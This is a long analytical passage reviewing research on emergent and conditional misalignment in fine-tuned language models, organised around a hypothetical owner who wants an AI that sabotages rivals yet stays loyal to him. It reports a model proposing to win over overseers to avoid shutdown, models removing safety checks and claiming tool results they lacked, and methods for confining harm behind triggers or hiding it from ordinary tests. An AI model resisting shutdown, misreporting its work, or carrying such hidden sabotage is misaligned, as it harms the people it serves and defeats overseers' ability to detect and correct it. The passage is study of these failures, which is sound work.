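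Vetter and colleagues also investigated where the features come from by scoring a million web documents on each of 23 harmful features and reading the top thousand for each. For some features, these documents included fictional villains and stories of manipulation. For others, they included accounts of coercive control, some by vigilantes who described their violence as self-defence. The sarcasm features responded to mockery on almost any subject. This evidence is suggestive but only correlational, because the developers have not published the models' pretraining data and the team had to use a different collection of web pages.

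Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably produce misalignment. Even after the team cleaned them up and paired them with questions, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Similar material based on random documents gave 4.0%. One interpretation the team offers is that the model already has the character after pretraining, and fine-tuning ties it to the assistant's role. A trainer's examples would then matter mainly for which existing character they activate.

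Studies disagree about how often this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both in families with more than 200 billion weights. But all four of Vetter's models became misaligned with only 7 to 27 billion weights, so differences in data and scoring probably account for much of the disagreement. The 12-model study also found that models mastered the task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. The work on image classifiers suggests the opposite order, in which the simplest change comes first. If the 12-model result held for sabotage, the owner could perhaps keep his money by stopping training once the AI was competent.

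### Why a shared direction endangers the principal

A steering vector is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't depend on who would be harmed. If an AI learned sabotage as such a vector, its harmful character would still be active when it worked on its principal's accounts. To spare the principal, it would have to apply the vector only when dealing with rivals, which means learning to tell the two apart as well as learning to do harm. This is the best mechanical reason to expect uniform ruthlessness from training that leaves the principal out.

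The argument holds only if ordinary fine-tuning acts like steering, which it sometimes does. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on one layer of Gemma 3 12B for tasks such as always choosing the risky option. They then examined what an adapter added to the activations at 20 places in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage. The additions nearly always lay along a single line. But their size could vary with the text, and these tasks did not involve harming anybody.

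*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the changes harmful training made to a model's activations on the training prompts had "moderate-to-high" overlap with the changes on unrelated test questions. This is much closer to a single change shared by all prompts than to a separate change for each topic, though the overlap is not complete.

If the harm is mostly a general shift, a few good examples on any subject should undo it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, the misalignment rate was 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. (They give the total as 120 examples, though 35 times four is 140.) Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, brought the rate down to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a wider set of tests, however,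 some bad behaviours had still not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the model repaired with secure code, so good examples from another subject removed the general misbehaviour more thoroughly than the trained habit. Someone who wanted an AI that was ruthless only to outsiders might therefore train it on sabotage, then on a hundred or so examples of honest work on his own affairs. But the habit survived repair with examples from a different subject, and sabotaging a rival's accounts may be the same subject as looking after the owner's. In that case, the honest examples might weaken the sabotage too.

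### How a constant can produce a condition

Making the same addition for every prompt does not necessarily make a model behave the same way towards everyone. Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained a model to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. A fixed vector, always added to the last word fragment before the answer, was enough to do this, although they had expected to need an addition that varied with the prompt. On new prompts of the same kind, the model made the right choice almost every time.

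Attention offers a likely explanation. The last word fragment produces a list of numbers known as a query, every earlier fragment *j* produces a key *k*ⱼ, and an attention head draws most on the fragments whose keys best match the query. Adding a fixed vector *x* changes the query by a fixed amount *Qx*, where *Q* is the head's own matrix. The score of fragment *j* therefore changes by roughly

(*Qx*) · *k*ⱼ

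The vector *x* is the same for every prompt, but this product is large only if the prompt contains a fragment with a suitable key. The head therefore attends to the trigger and passes its content on when the trigger is present, and has little effect otherwise. When the researchers restored the original queries at every layer, the trigger stopped working, which fits this account, though they call the evidence preliminary.

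In the gradient model, a fixed vector can therefore increase *w*, the sensitivity to the outsider cue, as well as *b*. A rival's name could replace the trigger. But the training data in this experiment included contrast examples, which were safe choices without the trigger, so a trainer who leaves himself out of the data might not get the same result.

The results from Zhang and colleagues are also compatible with a harmful character that depends on the prompt. The misalignment they studied was broad but uneven, and a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could be used to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The more the activations on training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly they changed. An owner could use this overlap as a rough measure of his own cue strength *s*. If the model's activations on prompts about his affairs are much like those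 on prompts about rivals, he should expect the model to treat him as it treats them.

### Training data without a principal

Like the insecure-code examples, these fine-tuning sets contained no loyalty signal, and in most of them the user was the victim. A character who writes such answers betrays the people he serves, so a model trained on them would be expected to learn a disloyal character. An AI that sabotages rivals because its owner asked it to has not betrayed the person it serves.

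Villains in fiction often serve someone, and a loyal henchman fits the sabotage examples as well as a lone psychopath does. Even the toxic persona could be either kind of character. The airmen in its top-activating passage were callous about the people they shot at, but they were fighting for a side, and nothing in their conversation suggests they would have turned on it. In Gemma 2, a feature for rallying rhetoric, full of appeals to "we", produced misaligned answers 31% of the time. This feature is a fixed direction like any other, but a character who talks about "we" already divides people into insiders and outsiders.

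Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning also weakens features for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant. When they strengthened a feature for claims about the assistant's role in the misaligned medical version of Llama, its misalignment rate dropped from 23% to under 2%. Loyalty to an owner plausibly depends on the model's identity as an assistant. If sabotage training weakens that identity as medical training did, the owner could lose the AI's loyalty even if no villainous persona takes its place.

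OpenAI's loss test could help settle which character such training would favour, and it requires no fine-tuning. Researchers would write examples of sabotage on an owner's behalf, then compare how far the loss on them falls when they add the toxic persona to an unmodified model and when they instead add a feature for loyal soldiers or bodyguards. None of these teams ran the test on examples with both a principal and an outsider.

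### Harm as several traits

"Harmful" may also be too coarse a label for what the models learn. Wang and colleagues found that adding the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but didn't increase its factual errors. Adding a feature for satire did increase them. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No single feature reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight open models and 13 training sets. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could differ greatly in what they did wrong.

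Some kinds of harm threaten a principal more than others. When the OpenAI team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating at programming tests, it gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions about ruling the world or getting rich. But it became more willing to claim results from tools it could not use and to remove safety checks that got in its way, which a principal who tested only for open malice would have missed.

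In a small study posted on a forum, an independent researcher tried to separate the desire for power from malice. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of a Machiavellian character manoeuvring for influence at the office. The model then sought power in quite different settings, such as running a group of online gamers or facing shutdown. A language model scored its answers from 1 to 100, and the averages were 54 for covert power-seeking and 46 for overt misalignment. The researcher concluded that these are distinct traits and described the overt misalignment as relatively low.

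The study's design does not support much confidence in that conclusion. An average of 46 is not low, given that the original model scored low on both measures. The two scores come from different rubrics, so the eight-point gap is hard to interpret, and the order was reversed in questions about sharing out scarce resources. Before training, another language model had removed the examples with openly malicious intent, which by itself would tend to keep malice down. The researcher trained only two of the model's 64 layers and compared the result with the original model, not with one trained on ordinary office examples. The scores also don't show whose power the model was seeking, and in the published answers it was often its own. For example, when asked how it would persuade its overseers not to shut it down, the model proposed finding allies among them and subtly reinforcing how indispensable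 it was.

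## An experiment that forced harm to stay in one topic

If harmful training mainly strengthens a general harmful character, a trainer who wants only one kind of harm has to suppress the rest. In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and their colleagues tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on every other subject. This was surprisingly difficult. Once they had such a model, they compared it with one that had become bad in general, to find out why training tends to produce the general kind.

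### Adding good advice

GPT-4o wrote the data, which covered 12 medical topics with ten subtopics each. The team fine-tuned a 48-layer language model on 6,000 bad answers from ten of the topics. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of new medical questions, with no noticeable difference between the ten topics and the two it had never seen. It also gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. Replying to a sceptical reader, Soligo agreed that the medical and general answers were both forms of advice, but she thought that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to recommending a pyramid scheme or the murder of a husband was a considerable step.

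The team first mixed the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, much as the owner of the trading firm might add examples of honest work on his own accounts. This didn't keep the harm within medicine, so the team turned to a penalty instead.

| Training data | Bad answers on medicine | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
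| One part bad medical advice in six | no rate given | still broadly misaligned |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty on other subjects | up to 65% | 0% |

In the odds calculation, a handful of contrast examples was enough to make the conditional policy the favourite, but in this experiment even five good answers for every bad one were too few. The gradient model fits this result better. With a weak cue and five good examples per bad one, *b* stops rising when the chance of harm is roughly 17% on every kind of input. With twelve, it stops at roughly 8%, and the trained model looks as if it has learned nothing. If the gradient model is right, more training might have made the mixture work by giving *w* time to grow, but the team's results don't settle that.

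Mixing harmless data into the training set sometimes keeps harm within one topic. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with seven billion weights on bad medical advice. Adding 5% harmless data reduced general misalignment from about 20% to between 1.5% and 5%, while the rate of bad medical answers stayed at about 52%.

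### A penalty on other subjects

The method that worked for Soligo and Turner's team was a KL penalty, a training term that punishes departures from the original model's output probabilities. Each training step reduced the sum

loss on bad medical answers + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. One common form is

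Σ *p*₀(*w*) ln(*p*₀(*w*)/*p*(*w*))

where *p*₀(*w*) is the probability that the original model gives to the next word *w*, *p*(*w*) is the fine-tuned model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all possible words. It is zero if the two models agree. If the original model gives one word 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1, while the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5, it comes to about 0.37.

The penalty required text on other subjects, so the team had GPT-4o turn each medical question and its good and bad answers into an example from another field, such as finance, with as similar a structure as possible. The penalty applied to both good and bad answers, so the model had to match the original model's predictions even partway through a bad answer about finance.

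The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So a language model can hold the conditional policy. The training worked with a rank-32 adapter, a rank-1 adapter and even a single steering vector, all at layer 24. As in the experiment with the trigger and the risky choices, adding a fixed vector was enough to produce conditional behavior.

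A penalty has some advantages over contrast examples. A contrast example gives the model one written answer to imitate, including its quirks of style, while the penalty compares the model's probabilities for every possible next word with the original model's. The trainer can also strengthen the penalty without diluting the harmful data. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues got a similar result using bad medical advice, about 300 examples of good behaviour and a different model, Qwen3-8B. Adding the good examples to the training data did not prevent general misalignment, and weighting them heavily enough to prevent it made the model worse at the harmful task. A KL penalty on the same examples did better than the more elaborate methods the team tried.

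Applying the penalty to the behavior the model is supposed to learn makes that behavior harder to learn. When Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the bad medical advice itself, the rate of bad medical answers dropped from 52% to 36%. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes a method that needs no good examples. The researchers look for directions in the activations that correspond to unwanted concepts and remove them during fine-tuning. A model trained this way still learned to write vulnerable code, with a tenfold reduction in misalignment.

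With smaller values of λ, which make the penalty weaker, some of Soligo and Turner's models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions until the team scaled up the fine-tuned weights. These models had learned the general direction, but the penalty had kept it too small to show. With larger values of λ, scaling up the weights did not produce misaligned answers. If the owner of the trading firm used a weak penalty and tested his AI only in the ordinary way, he would probably conclude that it was loyal, so he would do better to scale up its fine-tuned weights and test it again.

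### Three comparisons of the narrow and general solutions

The team used the models trained with strong penalties as their narrow solutions. They compared each narrow vector with a general vector and each narrow adapter with a general adapter.

They first compared efficiency, meaning how low a loss a solution reaches with a small norm. They multiplied the weights of each finished solution by a range of factors and measured the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's. Although it typically changed the weights less, the general solution changed the model's behaviour more. Its KL divergence from the original model was about twice the narrow solution's, on both medical and general questions.

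A commenter found the difference in loss unsurprising, because the narrow model also had to satisfy the penalty during training, and adding a second goal usually makes a model somewhat worse at the first. This criticism seems fair. The narrow solutions were the best the team could find under a heavy penalty, and some of their extra loss may come from the penalty rather than from narrowness itself.

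Next came noise. For the steering vector and for each of the two matrices in an adapter, the team replaced the trained weights *x* with

*x*′ = √(1 − ε²)·*x* + ε·*y*

where *y* is noise at right angles to *x*. Suppose that *y* is as long as *x* and ε is 0.6. The new weights are then 80% of the old solution plus noise 60% as large. Because the two are at right angles, the total length doesn't change (0.64 + 0.36 = 1), so any rise in loss comes from a change of direction. At every level of noise, the loss rose more for the narrow solution, in all three setups. One caution is that noise of this kind is proportional to the size of the weights, so if a narrow adapter was larger than its general counterpart, it also received more noise in absolute terms.

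For the last comparison, the team removed the penalty from narrow models and kept training them on bad medical advice. The steering vector and the adapters all changed to the general solution. The commenter's criticism is weaker here, because both models now face the same loss and the narrow one doesn't stay narrow. When the team added the penalty to a generally misaligned model, it eventually became narrow. They did not find this surprising, because the added penalty strongly pushes the model away from the general solution, whereas in the other direction they had only removed the penalty.

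The gradient model predicts this drift if some loss remains on the harmful examples, because nothing keeps *b* low once the penalty is gone. The narrow models gave bad medical advice at most 65% of the time, so they probably had plenty of loss left. This makes the finding less alarming for an owner, who would lose his protection if he dropped the penalty and kept training his AI to sabotage rivals, but has no reason to do that. Whether the narrow behaviour would survive someone else's training on unrelated data is a separate question, and probably a more important one for an AI with a hidden loyalty.

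Zhang and colleagues looked for a route by which gradient descent would find a narrow solution unaided. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice while varying the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes over a run. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better general behaviour. On their larger sets of questions, the biggest such difference in behaviour was about four points on a 100-point scale. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They varied the schedule for only one model and one set of data, but the result agrees with the forum report's finding that a trainer who does nothing special about the other subjects gets the general solution.

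### A few examples, many times over

The team found that they could train a narrow model without the penalty or the good advice by repeating a very small number of distinct examples many times. This took about four examples with a rank-1 adapter and between 15 and 25 with a rank-32 adapter. A model may be able to fit so few examples by learning their specific details instead of a general character, but this is a guess.

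The method has serious drawbacks. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin. With only five examples, the rank-1 adapter sometimes became misaligned in general. An owner who relied on this method would have an AI that seldom sabotaged anybody, and a difference of one example could make it behave badly towards him too.

### The cost of an imperfect test

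The general solution's lower loss is puzzling because all the training questions were medical, and both policies produce bad advice on medical questions. One reader readily accepted that "be cartoonishly evil" was the simpler policy, but was surprised that it was also better at giving bad medical advice.

Turner replied that the narrow policy has to tell whether each question is medical, and may do so imperfectly. He compared the two models to two children who grew up watching a parent punch doctors, one of whom now hits everyone while the other hits only doctors. It wouldn't be strange if the child who hits everyone were better at hitting doctors. Cross-entropy loss makes the narrow policy's errors in identifying medical questions matter more, because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

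An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. There are 100 medical questions, and each answer is treated as a single choice. The general model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.80 on every question, for a loss of 0.22 each. The narrow model correctly classifies 95 of the questions as medical and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.90, for a loss of 0.11 each. It misclassifies the other five and gives the bad answer its original probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9 each.

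| | Average probability of the bad answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Narrow model, five questions missed | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Narrow model, one question in 1,000 missed | 0.90 | 0.11 |

With five misses, the narrow model is the more harmful of the two on average, but its loss is twice as high. It has to miss fewer than about 1.7% of the questions to have the lower loss. Turner said this was a possibility, but that he was not yet claiming it was exactly what happened. The team had not looked at the probabilities of individual answers.

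The reader was not persuaded, arguing that language models are surely very good at telling when a question is medical, and that the narrow model could assume it is when in doubt. Treating a few dental questions as medical would not make the model say it would invite Hitler to dinner. The last row of the table supports this objection, since a model that hardly ever misclassifies a question incurs almost no extra cross-entropy loss.

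Another commenter replied that the difficulty comes from uncertainty rather than outright error. For example, a question about jaw pain could be medical or dental, and it may be unclear whether dentistry is one of the subjects on which the model should give bad advice. A narrow model that is only 95% sure has to hedge, as in the odds calculation, while a model that gives bad advice on everything doesn't have to make that distinction. The commenter called this a hypothesis and suggested testing whether the narrow model becomes less confident in its bad advice as questions look less medical.

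It still doesn't explain why the model can't treat every doubtful case as medical. The penalty may be the reason. It applied to text that closely matched the medical examples but came from other fields, so a model that leaned towards "medical" would have been penalised there, and the narrow models had to avoid errors in both directions. But this can only explain why the narrow solutions had a higher loss under the penalty. It can't explain why ordinary fine-tuning ends in general misalignment, because without a penalty a loose test doesn't raise the loss. The gradient model explains general misalignment without any misfires, as long as the network already has a strong general direction.

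If Turner's explanation is even partly right, it matters more for identity than for medicine, because identity is probably harder to recognise. One reader wondered whether first training the model to classify questions as medical or non-medical would make it easier to fine-tune the two kinds separately. In the gradient model, this means raising *s* before the harmful training begins. The owner could similarly teach his AI to work out who would lose from an act before teaching it sabotage.

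### From medicine to a principal

Another commenter on the forum report questioned the assumption behind the comparison. Comparing "be misaligned" with "if medical, be misaligned", the commenter wrote, takes for granted that bad medical advice and bad political opinions belong to one direction, when the interesting part is why they do. For medicine, the persona features offer a reasonable answer. In the texts that models learn from, people who would knowingly give a patient harmful advice are seldom decent about everything else. It is less certain that this is true of people who harm a rival firm. If harming rivals and betraying one's employer don't share a direction, the narrow policy is much easier for the owner to train than the figures for medicine suggest.

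As in the insecure-code experiment, the victim was the user the model was serving. The only thing that resembled loyalty was the original model's good conduct on other subjects, which the penalty preserved. An owner could use the same method by training his AI on sabotage while applying a KL penalty to prompts about his own affairs. He wouldn't have to write examples of loyal behaviour, because the penalty would keep the AI's answers to those prompts close to the original model's.

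That standard might not suit someone plotting to seize power. A commercial model is honest with its user about his accounts, but it is also supposed to refuse to help him seize power. A penalty that holds the AI to its original conduct towards its principal would preserve both the honesty and the refusals. To remove the refusals, the plotter would have to train the AI on prompts about himself, where the penalty can no longer protect him fully. This is a small problem for a businessman who wants ordinary bookkeeping from an AI that sabotages his competitors, but it may be a large one for someone who wants AIs to serve as soldiers.

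He would also have to choose the prompts for the penalty carefully. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2B, to find greatest common divisors, using data in which every answer a user proposed was correct. The model learned to agree with wrong answers too, in arithmetic and other subjects. Examples of the model correcting users about capital cities did not stop it from agreeing with wrong divisors; only examples about divisors did. They conclude that good examples may protect mainly closely related subjects. If that holds for loyalty, a penalty on prompts about the owner's letters and travel plans would do little to protect his bank accounts, which an AI trained to sabotage firms is most likely to damage.

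The three comparisons used changes to a single layer, but this is probably not a serious limitation, because Soligo said in the comments that adapters on all the layers gave similar results. She also said that an adapter on layer 29, 30 or 31 alone can produce a narrow solution without any penalty, though a weak one that seldom gives the bad advice. The reason is unclear, but those layers come after the central ones, where general misalignment is easiest to induce, so an adapter there may act too late to make much use of the general direction.

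How the team made its data may matter more than the layer. GPT-4o wrote the bad answers under a short instruction to be misaligned in a subtle, narrow and plausible way. One commenter was not shocked that fine-tuning instilled a two-sentence instruction of this kind more easily than a longer one with a condition in it. The commenter thought the important point was how little information about character is needed to produce such answers, not the use of an instruction in itself. An owner would probably generate his sabotage examples in a similar way, by telling a model to damage his rivals on his behalf. The short description that best accounts for those examples might then already include whose side the AI is on.

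## Harm that stays behind a cue in the training data

Soligo and Turner's team needed a penalty to keep bad advice within medicine. In several other experiments, something in the prompt marked the harmful training examples, and the harmful behavior stayed confined to certain prompts without a penalty. Betley and colleagues ran an early version alongside their main insecure-code experiment. In their training set, answers to coding requests contained a vulnerability if the request included a trigger phrase and were secure otherwise. The trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions that included the trigger, and behaved well without it.

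Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore produce a policy that is harmful only when a trigger is present. When the trigger was present, though, the misbehaviour went well beyond code, and the victim was still the user.

A model can also pick up a cue that nobody planted. GPT-4o trained on the original insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, but 65% of the time when the researchers reworded their questions to evoke coding. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) suggests that fine-tuning lowers the loss both by shifting the model's behaviour everywhere and by teaching tendencies tied to particular features of the prompt. In the gradient model, these are *b* and *w* respectively. If something removes the first and leaves the second, the model shows broad harmful behaviour only when the prompt resembles the harmful training data, which the paper calls conditional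 misalignment.

The cue can be as trivial as a request for an unusual answer format. In an earlier experiment that Dubiński and colleagues describe, a team including Betley trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. The questions for those 90 answers all requested the unusual format. When later questions included the same request, the model gave its name as "Hitler" 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the general questions. Without the request, it behaved normally.

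### Cues without contrast examples

Both of these training sets contained contrast examples, which may have taught the model when not to behave harmfully. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, left them out and fine-tuned three open models only on bad medical advice. Every question ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag, and every answer followed it. He then asked the models the eight general questions from the insecure-code experiment, with and without the instruction. He repeated the procedure with risky financial advice and with dangerous sports recommendations.

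| Model | Medicine, without cue | Medicine, with cue | Finance, without cue | Finance, with cue | Sports, without cue | Sports, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% | 16.25% | 40.0% | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% | 13.75% | 21.25% | 1.25% | 8.75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% | 6.25% | 32.5% | 2.5% | 26.25% |

The medical result is surprising under the odds calculation, which favours the shorter rule, "misbehave", but the gradient model allows it if the tags are a strong cue. If the original Llama would give a misaligned answer one time in a thousand, its medical results correspond to a cue strength of about 2.5. That estimate depends on a single misaligned answer out of 400.

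This is the most encouraging result so far for an owner whose training data contains no examples of loyalty to him. He might be fairly safe if every sabotage prompt carries a cue as obvious as the tags and no prompt about his own affairs does.

The finance column is a reason not to rely on this, because the same calculation gives Llama a cue strength of only about 0.3 there, with the same tags. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are part of so much general knowledge that a model can't easily keep them separate. A simpler possible explanation is that one of the eight questions asks how to make a quick buck, which is a request for financial advice. A model that answered it badly every time and the other seven well would score 12.5%. If that accounts for much of the finance result, the topic acted as a second cue, which was still present when the tags were left out.

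When Saxena added some harmless advice without tags to the finance data as contrast examples, the rates without the cue fell to 2.5% for Qwen, 6.25% for Llama and zero for Gemma. He concludes that harmless data play no part in drawing the boundary, which fits his medical results but not his finance results.

The study has other limits. One independent researcher ran it, using only LoRA adapters and eight questions. He describes taking 400 answers per condition, but every finance and sports rate is a multiple of 1.25%, as it would be with 80 answers, so a sports rate of 1.25% may be a single bad answer.

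Other experiments suggest that almost any fixed feature of the training prompts can become a cue. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a forum post from February 2026 by Maxime Riché and a co-author, covers seven sets of training data from earlier studies. In some runs, every training prompt began with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. One such sentence considerably reduced the general misalignment caused by training on insecure code when the researchers tested the model without the sentence. Switching from Qwen's default opening instruction in training to "You are a helpful assistant." in testing had a similar effect. In an experiment that taught a model to answer in Spanish and in capitals, however, irrelevant sentences made both habits spread further. Each result comes from a single training run.

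An owner who generates all his sabotage examples from one template may unknowingly teach the AI to sabotage whenever it sees that template. The AI would then do little against rivals he describes in other words, and it might sabotage him if his bookkeeping software used the same header. The obvious remedy is to vary the wording. In the forum post's experiments, varying the prompts that asked for the bad behaviour usually made the behaviour spread beyond the prompt. But it also spread to general questions, so an owner who varies everything except the target's identity is relying on identity to be a strong cue.

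### Where the edge of a condition falls

A trainer who has tied harm to a cue still has to know what else will trigger the harm. Saxena tested this by rewording the instruction about tags. Qwen gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original wording, 11.2% with a close paraphrase and 10.0% with a vaguer one. He also trained a version whose cue was an instruction to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck". That version gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with the trained phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck", which it had never seen in training.

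He takes this as evidence that the models respond to meaning rather than exact words. The test can't quite establish that, because both paraphrases still named the tags and every duck phrase still contained "duck". A model that had learned to react to a single word would have produced much the same figures.

An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues gives better evidence. They made 3,000 fish and seafood recipes that each contained something poisonous, and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes. One recipe for baked cod called for a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then tested the models on the eight general questions and a marine-themed version of each.

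With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of questions about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of questions about guests for a seafood dinner party. For the ordinary versions of these questions, the rate was zero. The recipes had nothing to do with the maritime industry, and the question about it mentions neither fish nor cooking. Harm in the training data depended on whether the dish contained fish, but the model learned a broader condition, closer to "this has something to do with the sea".

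The data permitted that because all the safe recipes were for dishes without fish. No example showed the model behaving well in a marine setting, so nothing in training penalised it for extending the harmful behaviour too broadly. This is a smaller version of the choice between two policies, since "fish dishes" and "anything marine" both fit every example.

Harm also spilled over to questions where the condition was absent. The study's main text gives a rate of zero on ordinary questions for every mixture, but the fuller results in its appendix show that GPT-4.1 misbehaved on several of them even with only 10% poisoned recipes. This spillover was more visible at 30%. GPT-4o showed less spillover.

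Unrelated instructions can also change how often a cue triggers the harmful behavior. In the model with the Hitler answers, Dubiński and colleagues kept the unusual format and added an instruction to be funny when role-playing. The share of answers in which the model called itself Hitler rose from 31% to 69%. An instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing reduced the share to zero. Either change would have been hard to predict from the training data.

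The overlap in activations that Zhang and colleagues measured may partly explain why the harm spread from fish recipes to questions about the sea. A question about a fishing trip presumably shares more activations with a cod recipe than a question about a road trip does. Nobody has checked this for the recipe models.

### Harmful code mixed with ordinary chat

The recipes differed from one another in only one respect. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed two kinds of data that had almost nothing in common, the original insecure code and ordinary requests for help that GPT-4.1 had answered well. They tested the resulting models with the eight questions alone, and then with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. That instruction is harmless, but it resembles the coding data.

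| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no coding cue | GPT-4o, coding cue | GPT-4.1, no coding cue | GPT-4.1, coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Adding one ordinary conversation to the training data for every nine pieces of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o look almost harmless without the cue. But cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly changed how it behaved when the cue was present. The gradient model predicts this for a strong cue, because the ordinary conversations lower only *b*.

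The exact wording of the instruction wasn't essential. Templates from a web application had a similar effect, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a weaker one. Of all the cues in these experiments, that note was the closest to a fact about a person, but it gave the user's occupation, not whether the AI should be loyal to the user.

Individual questions can depart from the averages. On the question that offers the model one wish, misalignment when the cue was present fell over part of the range as the share of insecure code grew. The team trained six models at each of three mixtures to check that this was not noise. An owner who tested one mixture and assumed that slightly less sabotage data would be safer could be wrong about particular situations.

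### Why mixing failed for medical advice

Soligo and Turner's team mixed good advice with bad medical advice but did not get the result they wanted, even with five good answers for every bad one. With GPT-4o, one good conversation in ten was enough.

| Harmful data | Harmless data | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, one part in six (forum report) | Good advice on other subjects | Still broadly misaligned | No test reported |
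| Medical advice, about 95% (Kaczér and colleagues) | General requests | 4.4%, down from 19.8% | No test reported |
| Poisoned fish recipes, 20%, GPT-4o (Dubiński and colleagues) | Safe recipes without fish | 0% on the three questions above | 1.4–8.7% |
| Insecure code, 20%, GPT-4o (Dubiński and colleagues) | Ordinary chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |

Model size doesn't explain why mixing failed in the fairly small open model in the forum report, though GPT-4o is presumably much larger. Kaczér and colleagues got most of the benefit in an even smaller model, with seven billion weights, and saw a similar pattern in one with 32 billion. Size could still affect how cleanly a model separates two kinds of prompt.

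The distinctness of the cue is a more promising explanation. A request for Python code looks very different from a chat about holiday plans, whereas a bad answer about vitamins and a good answer about pensions are both paragraphs of advice. In the gradient model, that would make the medical topic a weak cue. The recipe results fit this explanation less well, because GPT-4o kept the harm away from ordinary questions even though fish recipes have the same form as other recipes and good examples outnumbered bad ones four to one. Perhaps "fish" is a more distinct category for a model than "medical", or perhaps the poisoned recipes produced a weaker general shift. The low rates on marine questions suggest the second, but the comparison isn't enough to tell which is right.

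Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as success. Soligo and Turner's team wanted a model that often gave bad medical advice but misbehaved nowhere else, so they counted the 1:12 mixture as a failure because it suppressed both kinds of harm. Dubiński and colleagues were looking for any misbehaviour that survived behind a cue, so they counted a rate of a few per cent as a positive finding. By their standard, the diluted medical model might have been conditionally misaligned. To test this, one would have to ask it a question with a medical cue, such as what it would do as ruler of the world's hospitals, and no one has reported doing so.

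That does not resolve the conflict, because at one part in six the medical model was still misaligned on ordinary questions. The difference may come from the kind of harmless data used. Ordinary chat resembles the questions used to test for general misalignment, so training on it directly teaches the model to behave well on the test. Good advice about pensions resembles those questions less. Kaczér and colleagues observe that their general requests reduced misalignment more than the correct answers from the harmful domain that Wang and colleagues mixed in. This fits the explanation, though the two studies used different models.

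Kaczér and colleagues also found that some harmless examples are worth more than others. They scored each candidate example by

(*L*ₘ − *L*ₐ) / (*L*ₐ + ε)

where *L*ₐ is the loss of a well-behaved model on the example's answer, *L*ₘ is the average loss of several misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. A high score means that a misaligned model would be much less likely to give that answer. In the odds calculation, this is the sort of example that takes the most bits off the handicap. Refusals scored so highly that the researchers filtered them out, because too many of them made the models incoherent. Training with the best of the remaining examples cut general misalignment from 4.4% to 1.5% in the medical model and from 2.3% to 0.8% in a legal one, with the number of added examples unchanged at about 270. Each figure comes from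 a single run.

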